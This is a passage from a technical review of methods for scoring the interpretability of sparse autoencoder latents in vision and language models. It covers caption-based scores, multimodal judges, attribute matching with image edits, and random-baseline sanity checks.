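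A survey this small cannot show whether the AIS ranks latents as people would. Water was easier than branches for both the model and the people, but with only two latents they would agree on the order half the time by chance. The interval also runs from almost no agreement to near-perfect agreement, and it treats the 14 images as independent although they come from only two latents.

Narrowing the interval to about ±0.1 would take roughly 150 independent observations. If each observation were a separate latent rated by three people at the same speed, the study would take about 94 hours of their time. That is a lot for one survey, but much less than researchers have spent on studies of neurons.

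### What captions leave out

The explainer and the simulator can use only what the captioner wrote down. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most frequent words in the generated explanations were rather generic, and they expect this to lower the scores. The explanation for one of their latents mentions only vegetation, but in the excerpt they print, a cell captioned as blue sky with white clouds has an activation of 6, while a grassy cell has 5. We can't tell from the captions whether the sky cell contained leaves that the captioner ignored or the latent responds to outdoor backgrounds in general.

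The fixed grid also loses information. A cell may contain a wing without the head, so the captioner cannot tell which bird it belongs to. If a latent represents a posture or an arrangement of several objects, no single cell may show its concept. The averaging in step 2 also weakens the signal from small details. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so each cell covers 16 patch tokens. If a latent fires at its maximum on only one of them, such as a patch showing a bird's eye, its average for the cell is a sixteenth of that maximum, and the caption also describes everything else in the cell. A finer grid would reduce the averaging but give the captioner less context, and an 8 × 8 grid would need four times as many captions. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest instead dividing images into irregular regions that follow their contents.

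Errors also accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose a latent is perfectly monosemantic and fires equally on the quarter of cells that contain its concept, the explanation is right, and the simulator never misreads a caption. If the captions mention the concept in only 70% of those cells and in 5% of the others, the AIS is 0.69. If the explainer also finds the right concept for 60% of latents and the other 40% score zero, the mean AIS is 0.41, even though every latent is monosemantic. Chiaburu and colleagues report a highest mean of 0.43, and they acknowledge that a low score may come from the chain of models as well as from the latents.

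### Showing the images to the judge

A multimodal judge doesn't need captions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) were early to use one on SAE latents, in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents and K = 256 on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a chatbot that accepts images. For each latent, they took the five images with the highest average activation, blacked out the parts where the latent was least active, and asked a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, what the visible parts had in common. The larger model could also answer that it could not explain the latent.

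To score an explanation, they shortened it to a phrase such as "train tracks" and had a segmentation system outline everything in the image that fitted the phrase. They computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the outline and the active region divided by the total area the two cover. For 5,000 latents, the mean IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for a random baseline. The mean ranged from 0.39 for materials to 0.10 for colours.

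The baseline is easy to beat because it replaced each latent's top images with five random ones. A latent in this SAE fires on about 0.2% of tokens on average, so most random images contain little or no active area for an outline to overlap. A stricter baseline would keep the top images and use another latent's explanation.

Judges also assessed whether the explanations fitted the active regions. GPT-4o approved 89% of 600 explanations, while human experts approved 75% of 60. The human figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so GPT-4o was probably more lenient than the experts, though perhaps not by much.

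Direct naming has since become a routine step in other work. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a classifier that explains its predictions with a weighted list of latents named by a multimodal model. When it classifies a photograph as a bridegroom, the first reason listed is a bride in a white dress holding a bouquet. If a latent in such a system has the wrong name, the user gets a false reason for the prediction.

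Prompts for naming features can also hide polysemanticity. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a multimodal model receives nine top images with activation strengths from 0 to 10. The prompt describes each latent as looking for "some particular thing", and the model must write one sentence that begins with the main thing the latent finds. A latent that responds to dogs and teapots would still get a single name. A judge can report that a latent has two themes, or none, only if the prompt allows that answer.

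### Guessing from the subject of the collection

A judge given only a latent's top-activating images may name whatever usually appears in them. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, call this contextual bias. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the image encoders of two multimodal models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and compared two ways of explaining a latent. The first showed the model the latent's top five images, with either the inactive parts masked or a heatmap of the activations overlaid. The second, called steering, fed the encoder a blank white image, added the latent's direction to the encoder's activations, and asked the attached language model what the image showed.

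They then examined the 300 latents for which the two explanations differed most in IoU. Steering often accurately described a background, such as a tangle of thin branches with berries, while the top images led the model to describe an animal, such as a bird on a branch. With heatmaps, this happened for 125 latents in each encoder (42% of 300, although the paper prints 47.7% for Gemma 3). With masks, it happened for only 23 latents in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3, because the masks cover the animal.

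These counts do not give the rate for a whole dictionary, because the researchers selected the latents with the largest disagreement. They also treated the steering explanation as the correct one, so by definition steering could not make this error.

Masking the images does not fully solve the problem. Ferrando and colleagues tested the explanations by generating images from each one and measuring how often a generated image activated the latent more strongly than a random photograph, where chance is 0.5.

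| Explanation from | Gemma 3 encoder | InternVL3 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Top images with masks | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Heatmaps and steering together | 0.84 | 0.83 |

For Gemma 3, masks reduced contextual bias but produced worse explanations, probably because the hidden parts of the image sometimes help identify the concept. Steering alone was the weakest method and the combination was the strongest. Steering works only for encoders that feed a language model, so it could not explain a standalone DINOv2.

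The AIS has the same weakness in a collection with a single subject. Suppose a latent responds only to red feathers, and that 64 of the 160 test cells show some part of a bird and 16 show red feathers. A simulator given the explanation "bird feathers" that predicts activation on exactly the 64 bird cells gets a correlation of 0.41. That is above the mean for every SAE that Chiaburu and colleagues trained on CUB, although the explanation omits the color that distinguishes this latent from others. Scoring each latent with an explanation written for another latent in the same dictionary would show how much of the AIS comes from the shared subject.

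### Choosing between two similar images

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, made such guessing much less useful. Their test resembles detection on text and the psychophysics experiments on neurons. A multimodal judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, is given information about a latent, sees two new images, and predicts which one activates the latent more strongly, with chance at 50%. The researchers chose pairs that the encoder represents as very similar but that differ strongly in the latent's activation. A pair may be two photographs of similar birds, so knowing only that the latent relates to birds does not help.

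They trained SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2, using two collections of bird photographs, one of car photographs, and ImageNet. They tested 1,000 latents with five pairs each and varied what the judge saw: a written description of the latent, its top images, or its top images together with images that barely activate it. A further condition added "intervention" images, made by raising or lowering the latent in the encoder's activations for a photograph and using a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

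| Collection | Encoder | Description | Top images | Top and low images | Top, low and intervention images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds | SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB | DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB | SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars | DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars | SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
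| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

The first two columns of results measure how much is lost by describing images in words. GPT-5.6-Terra did better when it could see the top images than when it relied on its own descriptions of them. The gain was 1 to 6 points on birds and cars and less than 1 point on ImageNet, where the categories are broader and easier to describe. These gains probably understate the loss in the caption-based AIS, where the judge doesn't see the test images either.

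Gu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with *BrainExplore*, which got better answers from captions than from images. But the two used different models, and *BrainExplore* needed its model to state what 16 images share, while Gu and colleagues let the judge compare new images with examples without naming what they share. Both findings are consistent with the idea that models have trouble putting a shared visual property into words.

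Including images that barely activate the latent helped more than avoiding words in almost every setting. These images added 4 to 7 points on birds and cars and about 2 on ImageNet. Top images alone cannot show which of their common properties matters. If every top image shows a pale-tailed bird in flight, the latent may respond to the tail or to flying. A low activation on a photograph of a dark-tailed bird in flight would show that it responds to the tail. Explainers that see only strong activations, like most of those above, lack this evidence.

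Intervention images improved accuracy by another 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight settings and reduced it slightly in the other. These images are imperfect evidence, because when Gu and colleagues tested such interventions on patch latents, only 64% moved the latent's activation in the intended direction.

This test is better for comparing kinds of evidence than for scoring individual latents. With five pairs per latent, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 20 points. The 1,000 latents are also not typical of a dictionary. Gu and colleagues excluded latents that fire on more than 0.1% of images, but the average latent fires on about 0.5% in Pach and colleagues' CLIP dictionaries with an expansion factor of 4. Gu and colleagues also excluded latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background. Ferrando and colleagues found that judges were most likely to mistake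 these latents for animals, so the accuracies in the table may be too high for a dictionary that includes them.

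## Testing the scores against random controls and labelled concepts

A score for monosemanticity should be low for latents that mean nothing. Researchers can check this by computing the same score, as a control, on an SAE with random weights or on random activations. They can also check latents against known answers, such as concepts that people have labelled in images, or pairs of images that differ in one concept.

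What a control can show depends on which part of the set-up is random.

| What is random | What stays real | What a high score on the control suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The activations or the model's inputs | Only the scoring procedure | The score is high whatever the latents do |
| The SAE's weights | The model's activations | Similar inputs share latents even without SAE training |
| Only the latents' directions, or only the weights that decide when they fire | The rest of the SAE's training | An SAE can score well without finding the model's own features |
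| The weights of the model under study | The text or images, and the SAE's training | The latents may reflect the inputs and not what the model learned |

A similarity score can exceed its floor even when the SAE has random weights. An untrained TopK SAE multiplies an activation vector by a random matrix and keeps the K largest results. Two koala photographs have similar vectors, so they tend to activate the same latents. Images that share a latent are therefore more alike than images drawn at random.

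### Matching latents to labelled attributes

Klotz and colleagues used CUB, the collection of bird photographs, which has labels for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on CLS tokens from the last layer of a large CLIP encoder and a small DINOv2 encoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents. For every type except JumpReLU, they set K to 32 to match the average number of labelled attributes in a CUB photograph.

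They recorded whether each latent fires on each image and compared this pattern with the labels. Their basic measure is F1, which combines precision (of the images on which the latent fires, the share that have the attribute) with recall (of the images that have the attribute, the share on which the latent fires). F1 is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the latent fires on no image that has the attribute.

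One-to-one matching pairs each attribute with the latent that has the highest F1. This underrates a dictionary that spreads one attribute over several latents, so Klotz and colleagues developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds a small group of latents for each attribute:

1. List the images that have the attribute.
2. Find the latent whose firing pattern best fits the list.
3. Add it to the group, and count an image as predicted if any latent in the group fires on it.
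4. Remove the images on which the new latent fires from the list, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when another latent would not raise the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, which is three by default.

Step 2 uses a variant of F1 that can favour precision:

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

TP counts the listed images on which the latent fires, FN the listed images it misses, and FP the other images on which it fires. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary F1. The default is 0.5, at which each FP counts four times as much as each FN.

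Suppose a collection has ten images, and images 1 to 6 have the attribute. The table shows F₀.₅ for four latents at each step.

| Latent | Fires on images | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5, 7, 8 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0 |
| B | 1–3 | **0.83** | – | – |
| C | 4, 5 | 0.71 | **0.91** | – |
| D | 6, 9, 10 | 0.28 | 0.33 | **0.38** |
| F1 of the group with the best latent added | | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

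FBMP selects B and then C. It stops there because adding D would cover image 6 but also bring in images 9 and 10, lowering the group's F1 from 0.91 to 0.86. One-to-one matching would select A, with an F1 of 0.77. FBMP with β = 1 would also start with A and then stop, because later latents can add missed images but cannot remove false positives.

The MATCHScore of a dictionary is the average F1 of these groups over all attributes. Choosing the latents with the highest individual F1 works much less well than FBMP. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents on COCO, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.16, while groups chosen by FBMP scored 0.40.

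FBMP can combine alternatives, such as separate latents for striped sparrows and striped woodpeckers, but it cannot require two latents to fire together. To motivate the method, Klotz and colleagues describe a "striped belly" attribute that an SAE splits into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. An image has a striped belly only if both fire, but FBMP counts the image as having one if either fires.

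A wider dictionary also has more latents, so some will fit an attribute by chance. The MATCHScore of an untrained TopK SAE rose steadily as its width grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both collections and with both encoders. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width and call the result ΔMATCHScore.

The labels limit how well any dictionary can do. For the attribute "orange upperparts", the matched latents found birds with orange plumage, but in three of the four most strongly activating images the orange was on the underparts. No latent captured purple underparts, which are very rare in CUB. The latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no ball in view. Only the tennis case is clearly a fault that labels alone can hide, because balls and tennis courts usually appear together.

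### Editing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues used Flux2, an image-editing model, to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, so that they could separate an attribute from whatever accompanies it. For synCUB, the model changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird's pose and background. For synCOCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene.

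The test then looks at the latents that FBMP matched to the attribute on real photographs. For each pair, the response is 1 if the group switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it does not change. Δadd is the average response of the latents matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and Δrem is the average for the attribute that it removes. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score is

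TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Suppose 100 edits each change a bird's breast from solid to spotted. The "spotted" latents switch on in 50 pairs and off in 5, so Δadd is 0.45. The "solid" latents switch off in 40 pairs and on in 10, so Δrem is −0.30, and the TAPAScore is 0.75. The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where edits only remove objects and Δadd is set to 0. Scores from the two collections are therefore not comparable.

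The edits also differ in quality. People checked all 2,534 pairs in synCOCO. For synCUB, a classifier flagged 54% of the 3,063 pairs, and people reviewed only the flagged pairs and removed 130 of them (about 8%). In a later blind check of 300 synCUB pairs, reviewers rejected 21% of the flagged pairs and 11% of the unflagged ones. Probably more than a tenth of the synCUB pairs are faulty, which would tend to lower every dictionary's TAPAScore.

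A latent that switches on and off at random could respond to the right edit by chance. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often latents changed state when the edit did not touch their matched attributes. This happened 12% of the time on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They describe this drift as low, but on synCUB about one unrelated attribute in five appears to change. Some of the drift may come from edits that altered more than they should have.

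### Which scores detect training

Klotz and colleagues then computed their own scores and three existing ones for trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations, all with CLIP. The feature monosemanticity score (FMS) uses a predictor trained to relate latents to labelled attributes. CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the encoder's space remain neighbours in the SAE's code.

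| Score | Untrained SAE compared with trained SAEs | Random activations compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Little difference | Little difference |
| FMS | Little difference on CUB, lower on COCO | Little difference on CUB, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | Much higher | Lower |
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |

Only MATCHScore and TAPAScore passed on both collections. CKNNA's result makes sense because random projections keep similar vectors close together, so an untrained SAE can preserve neighbourhoods better than a trained one that has used its capacity for reconstruction.

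The result for MS is harder to interpret because Klotz and colleagues describe MS only in words, as an activation-weighted similarity, and give no formula in the paper or its appendices. If they divided by the number of image pairs, as the preprint by Pach and colleagues does, every sparse code would score close to zero and the three conditions would score about the same. If they divided by the total weight, random activations should score well below a trained SAE, unless the judge encoder gives unrelated images a high similarity. On CUB, random activations would score high with any judge, because every photograph shows a bird. COCO's scenes are too varied for that explanation to apply.

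The experiment therefore shows that MS as Klotz and colleagues computed it cannot detect training, but not whether the corrected formula can. They also averaged MS over all latents, which they admit is not how its inventors meant it to be used. Repeating the control with the corrected formula and DINOv2 as the judge would take little compute.

Passing the control is a minimum requirement. It shows that MATCHScore and TAPAScore can distinguish an SAE that has learned something from one that has not, but the difference between two trained SAEs is much smaller.

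### Width from 128 to 4,096 latents

The table summarises how the two scores changed with width for SAEs on CLIP. "Matching" is ΔMATCHScore.

| SAE type | CUB: best matching at | CUB: TAPAScore | COCO: TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Follows matching | Declines beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Follows matching | Best at 2,048 |
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Declines beyond about 1,024 |
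| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Declines only at 4,096 |

On COCO, matching improved with width for all four SAE types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. On CUB, wider TopK dictionaries contained latents that fitted the labels better on real photographs but responded less reliably when only the labelled attribute changed. TAPAScore is useful because it measures this drop in reliability and matching does not. Across all the SAEs, matching scores and TAPAScore were positively correlated on CUB, but on COCO the correlation was near zero with FBMP and negative with one-to-one matching.

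Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate widths give the best trade-off, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. With DINOv2, TAPAScore declined much less at large widths, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 4,096 latents. On CUB, the reconstruction error on test images rose with width for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which is a sign of overfitting. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, so the widest dictionaries had about two latents for every three training images. For two of the four dictionary types, the best widths on CUB were in the range of 128 to 512 latents, which is narrower than CLIP's activation vectors, so those dictionaries are not overcomplete.

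Density also fell as width grew, because K stayed at 32. The average latent fires on 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 latents but on only 0.8% in one of 4,096, whereas the average CUB attribute appears in about 10% of photographs. Three average latents in the widest dictionary would cover at most 2.3% of the images, so their F1 for such an attribute could not exceed 0.37 even if they never fired wrongly. These latents might be clear and specific but still score low because the labels are too coarse.

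In a second experiment, Klotz and colleagues varied K from 8 to 128 in TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents. Matching on CUB was best at K = 16 and K = 32, which correspond to densities of 1.6% and 3.1%. The best width for TopK SAEs with K = 32 was 2,048, which also gives a density of 1.6%. Width may therefore affect matching largely by changing how often latents fire.

### Agreement with WordNet

A list of attributes has no matching label for a latent that responds to a broader or narrower concept than those listed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy and contains all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For example, Pembroke corgis fall under corgis, and corgis under dogs.

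For each latent, Olson and colleagues listed the ImageNet classes on which it fires and found the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. Ontological coverage is the share of that category's classes on which the latent fires. If a latent fires on six of the eight classes in a category, its coverage is 0.75. If it fires on all eight and also on teapots, the narrowest common category may contain hundreds of classes, which would bring its coverage close to 0. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this may penalize a coherent latent too heavily for a single stray class. The measure also favors latents that fire on only one class, because their coverage is automatically 1.

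They compared SAE latents from all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model with the model's neurons and with random vectors.

| | Number of units | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

SAE training therefore produced about 80 times as many latents with near-perfect coverage as chance did. In layer 36 alone, 90 latents exactly covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The comparison with chance is good evidence that some latents match human categories. But the 479 latents are only 0.1% of the total. Many of the others may represent colours, textures or settings that WordNet's tree of objects does not contain, and early layers had very little SAE activity to measure. Coverage is therefore more useful for confirming that a particular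 latent is meaningful than for estimating how many latents are.

### Why the metrics of vision SAEs disagree

Without labels, researchers might hope that several imperfect metrics at least agree with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this on the 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and image collection for which they had computed AIS. They also computed R², density, MS and three measures of structure:

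- **Coherence** is the largest cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign. A low value means that no two latents are near copies.
- **The OOD score** is 1 minus the average cosine between each direction and the real activation vector closest to it. A low value means that directions resemble actual data.
- **Connectivity** is the share of pairs of latents that fire together on at least one image.

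Only three correlations were stronger than ±0.6, the paper's threshold for a strong correlation, and all were among density, coherence and the OOD score. Dictionaries with sparser codes tended to have higher coherence, meaning that their most similar pairs of directions were closer together, although SAE builders want both sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions. MS and AIS had no strong correlation with each other or with any other metric. Across the 27 averages in the paper, the correlation between MS and AIS is −0.33, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few points.

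Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric that works without labels is enough to verify interpretability. This is reasonable, but the matrix supports it only weakly. Connectivity was exactly 1 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The SAE types also had densities of 50%, 20% and 0.8%, so any metric that depends on density mostly separates the three types. The MS values have a more serious problem.

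Those values run from 0.0004 to 0.106, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the work of Pach and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues contrast their SAEs, trained on patch tokens, with the earlier ones, trained on CLS tokens. But their appendix divides by the number of image pairs, as the preprint does, and not by the total weight. For a large collection, their formula gives approximately

MS ≈ ā² × s̄

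where ā is the latent's average rescaled activation over all images, including the inactive ones, and s̄ is the weighted average similarity, which is what the corrected formula measures. Because s̄ cannot exceed 1, MS cannot exceed ā². If a latent fires on a tenth of the images at half its maximum strength, ā is 0.05 and MS is at most 0.0025, even if all its images are identical.

The formula therefore explains why every value is low, and the density of the codes explains their order. In all nine combinations of encoder and collection, the ReLU SAE had the highest MS, followed by the TopK SAE and then the matching pursuit SAE. The ReLU scores were 5 to 8 times the matching pursuit scores. With the corrected formula, Pach and colleagues found instead that sparser codes scored higher. Taking each latent's highest activation over all patches raises ā further for dense codes, because a latent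 that fires on half the patches will fire somewhere in nearly every image.

The judge encoder explains much of the remaining variation. Chiaburu and colleagues used a different judge for each encoder: SigLIP for the ViT, the ViT for DINOv2, and DINOv2 for SigLIP. For every SAE type and collection, MS was highest for the ViT and lowest for SigLIP. DINOv2 gives unrelated photographs similarities near zero, so using it as the judge would lower SigLIP's scores whatever SigLIP's latents represent. DINOv2's raw neurons scored between 0.060 and 0.061 at all four layers the researchers tested, which shows how little the measure responds to content.

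The matrix therefore can't show whether AIS agrees with a properly normalised MS. Researchers could check this by recomputing MS from the same activations, without training new SAEs.

### Random models and random directions in language

Language-model researchers have run stronger controls on scores that depend on written explanations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model itself. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs (K = 32, expansion factor 64) on several versions of each one:

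- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

They scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise version were close to chance. The score in that model thus depends on real text but hardly on what the model learned from it. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their scores.

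The explanations can be accurate despite the overlap. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a latent that fires only on that word, and "the word *river*" correctly explains it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads across different tokens. In randomised models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained model the spread grew with depth. Fuzzing can therefore fairly test whether a latent has a simple description without testing whether the latent reflects anything the model learned.

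The same ambiguity probably applies to images. A random image encoder would still give similar vectors to similar pictures, and its latents might respond consistently to colours or simple textures. Klotz and colleagues randomised the SAE and the activations but not the encoder, so their controls do not test whether this happens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and froze parts of the SAE at random values. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. One baseline froze the latents' directions, and another froze the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

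For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents and took a balanced detection test on 100 text sequences for each, where chance is 0.5. The table gives results at L0 = 160. The reconstruction row is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other rows are for BatchTopK SAEs.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (R²) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
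| Detection score | 0.90 | 0.88 | Not stated in the text | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Editing facts through latents | About 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. The range for frozen directions covers L0 values of 160 and above.

The soft-frozen baseline almost matches full training, but its directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a new, learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a very strong match to a real feature. The fully frozen baselines are the better test, and they do much worse at reconstruction and editing. Frozen directions did match full training in one test of how well the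 single best latent identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, with both scoring 0.70 at L0 = 225. Klotz and colleagues' untrained MATCHScore rises with width for a similar reason, because one of tens of thousands of latents will often fit a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested R² on artificial data. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with a matching 3,200 latents and L0 of 20. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite an R² of about 67%. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all reached an R² of about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. In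 this second case, the most common 8% of directions account for over half of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

The artificial directions occur independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs in general. Clearly beating the frozen baselines would be better evidence that an SAE has learned real features.

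Chiaburu and colleagues' vision study may already contain such a baseline by accident. Their ReLU SAEs have a coherence of 0.3146 for DINOv2 on all three image collections, and 0.2111 for both the ViT and SigLIP on all three. Dictionaries that had adapted to different images and encoders would not agree to four decimal places. The values are also close to those expected by chance, because the largest cosine among 12,288 random directions is about 0.21 in 768 dimensions and 0.29 in DINOv2's 384.

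The most likely explanation is that these dictionaries stayed near their random starting points and training mainly changed the encoder. Their high R², between 93% and 99%, is consistent with this, since about 6,100 active latents can easily reconstruct a 768-dimensional vector from random directions. Yet their average AIS was more than three times that of the TopK SAEs. If this explanation is right, the AIS for images can also be high for dictionaries whose directions are largely random. Training a ReLU SAE with its directions frozen at their random starting values and scoring it in the same way would test this.

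## Whether images are easier to judge than text

If images are easier to judge than text, a vision dictionary will score higher than an equally clear language-model dictionary, so any comparison between the two has to account for how hard each is to judge. The arguments and the few measurements so far fit the view that images are easier to recognise than text but harder to name, though no study appears to have tested both claims on the same people.

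### Context and speed

Pach and colleagues argue that an image needs no surrounding context to make sense, while a word does. A photograph of a river bank is clear on its own, but the word "bank" could mean a riverside or a business until the reader sees the sentence. Images should also be faster to judge. A person can take in a grid of 16 photographs at a glance, whereas 16 excerpts of 32 tokens contain roughly 380 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. The reader then has to work out what the highlighted tokens have in common.

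The argument about context holds for latents trained on CLS tokens but is much weaker for patch tokens, as the "Despair" latent showed. In a vision transformer, the cause of a patch token's activation can lie anywhere in the image. Text has a similar problem, but the search is narrower. In models such as Gemma and Pythia, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the cause of an activation lies at or before the highlighted token.

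### Several concepts in every picture

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that advances with language-model SAEs have not carried over well to images, mainly because visual concepts are ambiguous and hard to label. A latent that fires on pictures of dogs might stand for dogs in general, one breed or something the dogs are doing.

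Showing more images removes much of this ambiguity. Suppose that 20 irrelevant properties, such as an outdoor setting or a blurred background, each appear in 80% of photographs, independently of the latent and of one another. On average, about 6.6 of them will appear in all of the latent's five strongest images, but only about 0.6 in all of its 16 strongest. More images do not help rule out properties that nearly always accompany the concept, such as the court around a tennis ball.

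To separate such properties, a researcher has to change one and keep the rest fixed. Klotz and colleagues consider this particularly difficult in vision because attributes in images rarely change in isolation. They say this is why the field relies on hand-picked examples and on structural measures such as sparsity. In text, a researcher can replace one word and keep the rest, though the new sentence may be odd. Changing one attribute of an image requires an editing model, which may also change others.

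Text latents are also easier to name because the name and the evidence are both text. An explanation of a text latent can quote the word that activates it. For an image latent, the explainer has to describe images in words, and many textures, arrangements and positions have no common name.

### Recognising a latent and naming it

A latent is easy to recognise if a judge who has seen some examples can pick out new ones. It is easy to name if the judge can also write a description that lets someone else pick them out. Intruder and odd-one-out tests require only recognition, while detection and the autointerpretability score also require a description. A vision dictionary could therefore do as well as a language-model dictionary on an intruder test but worse on detection.

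Existing recognition results do not show a clear advantage for either medium. In Dreyer and colleagues' odd-one-out study, people scored about 78% of the way from chance to perfect on image neurons. Paulo and Belrose scored about 72% of the way on the most strongly activating text excerpts. This small gap is weak evidence that images are easier to judge, because Dreyer and colleagues excluded inaccurate raters and the two tests used different kinds of units.

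*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to measure separately how hard a latent is to name. For each of 100 randomly chosen latents, four people and two multimodal models rated how interpretable a set of four generated images was and described what the set showed. The researchers then converted the descriptions into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and measured their spread, giving more weight to descriptions with higher ratings. A latent with high ratings and widely spread descriptions would be easy to recognise but hard to name.

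The researchers used both measures to compare three ways of generating images, and their own method had the highest ratings and the least spread. The measures therefore agreed on the best method, but they may not agree on individual latents. A small spread can also come from vagueness, since six raters who all write "an animal" agree perfectly without identifying the concept. The same procedure would work on text excerpts, which would allow a direct comparison of naming in images and text.

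### Twenty images and twenty texts for each CLIP feature

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in one shared space, so one SAE can be trained on both. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents and K = 32 on the outputs of both encoders, using about 2.9 million captioned images. For each live latent, they collected the 20 images and the 20 texts that activated it most.

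They embedded the images with a vision transformer and the texts with a sentence encoder, and computed the similarity s⁺ of every pair within each set. They did the same for 20 random images and 20 random texts to get comparison values s⁻. From these they computed two scores:

EmbSim = average of (s⁺ − s⁻) / s⁻

WinRate = share of pairs for which s⁺ > s⁻

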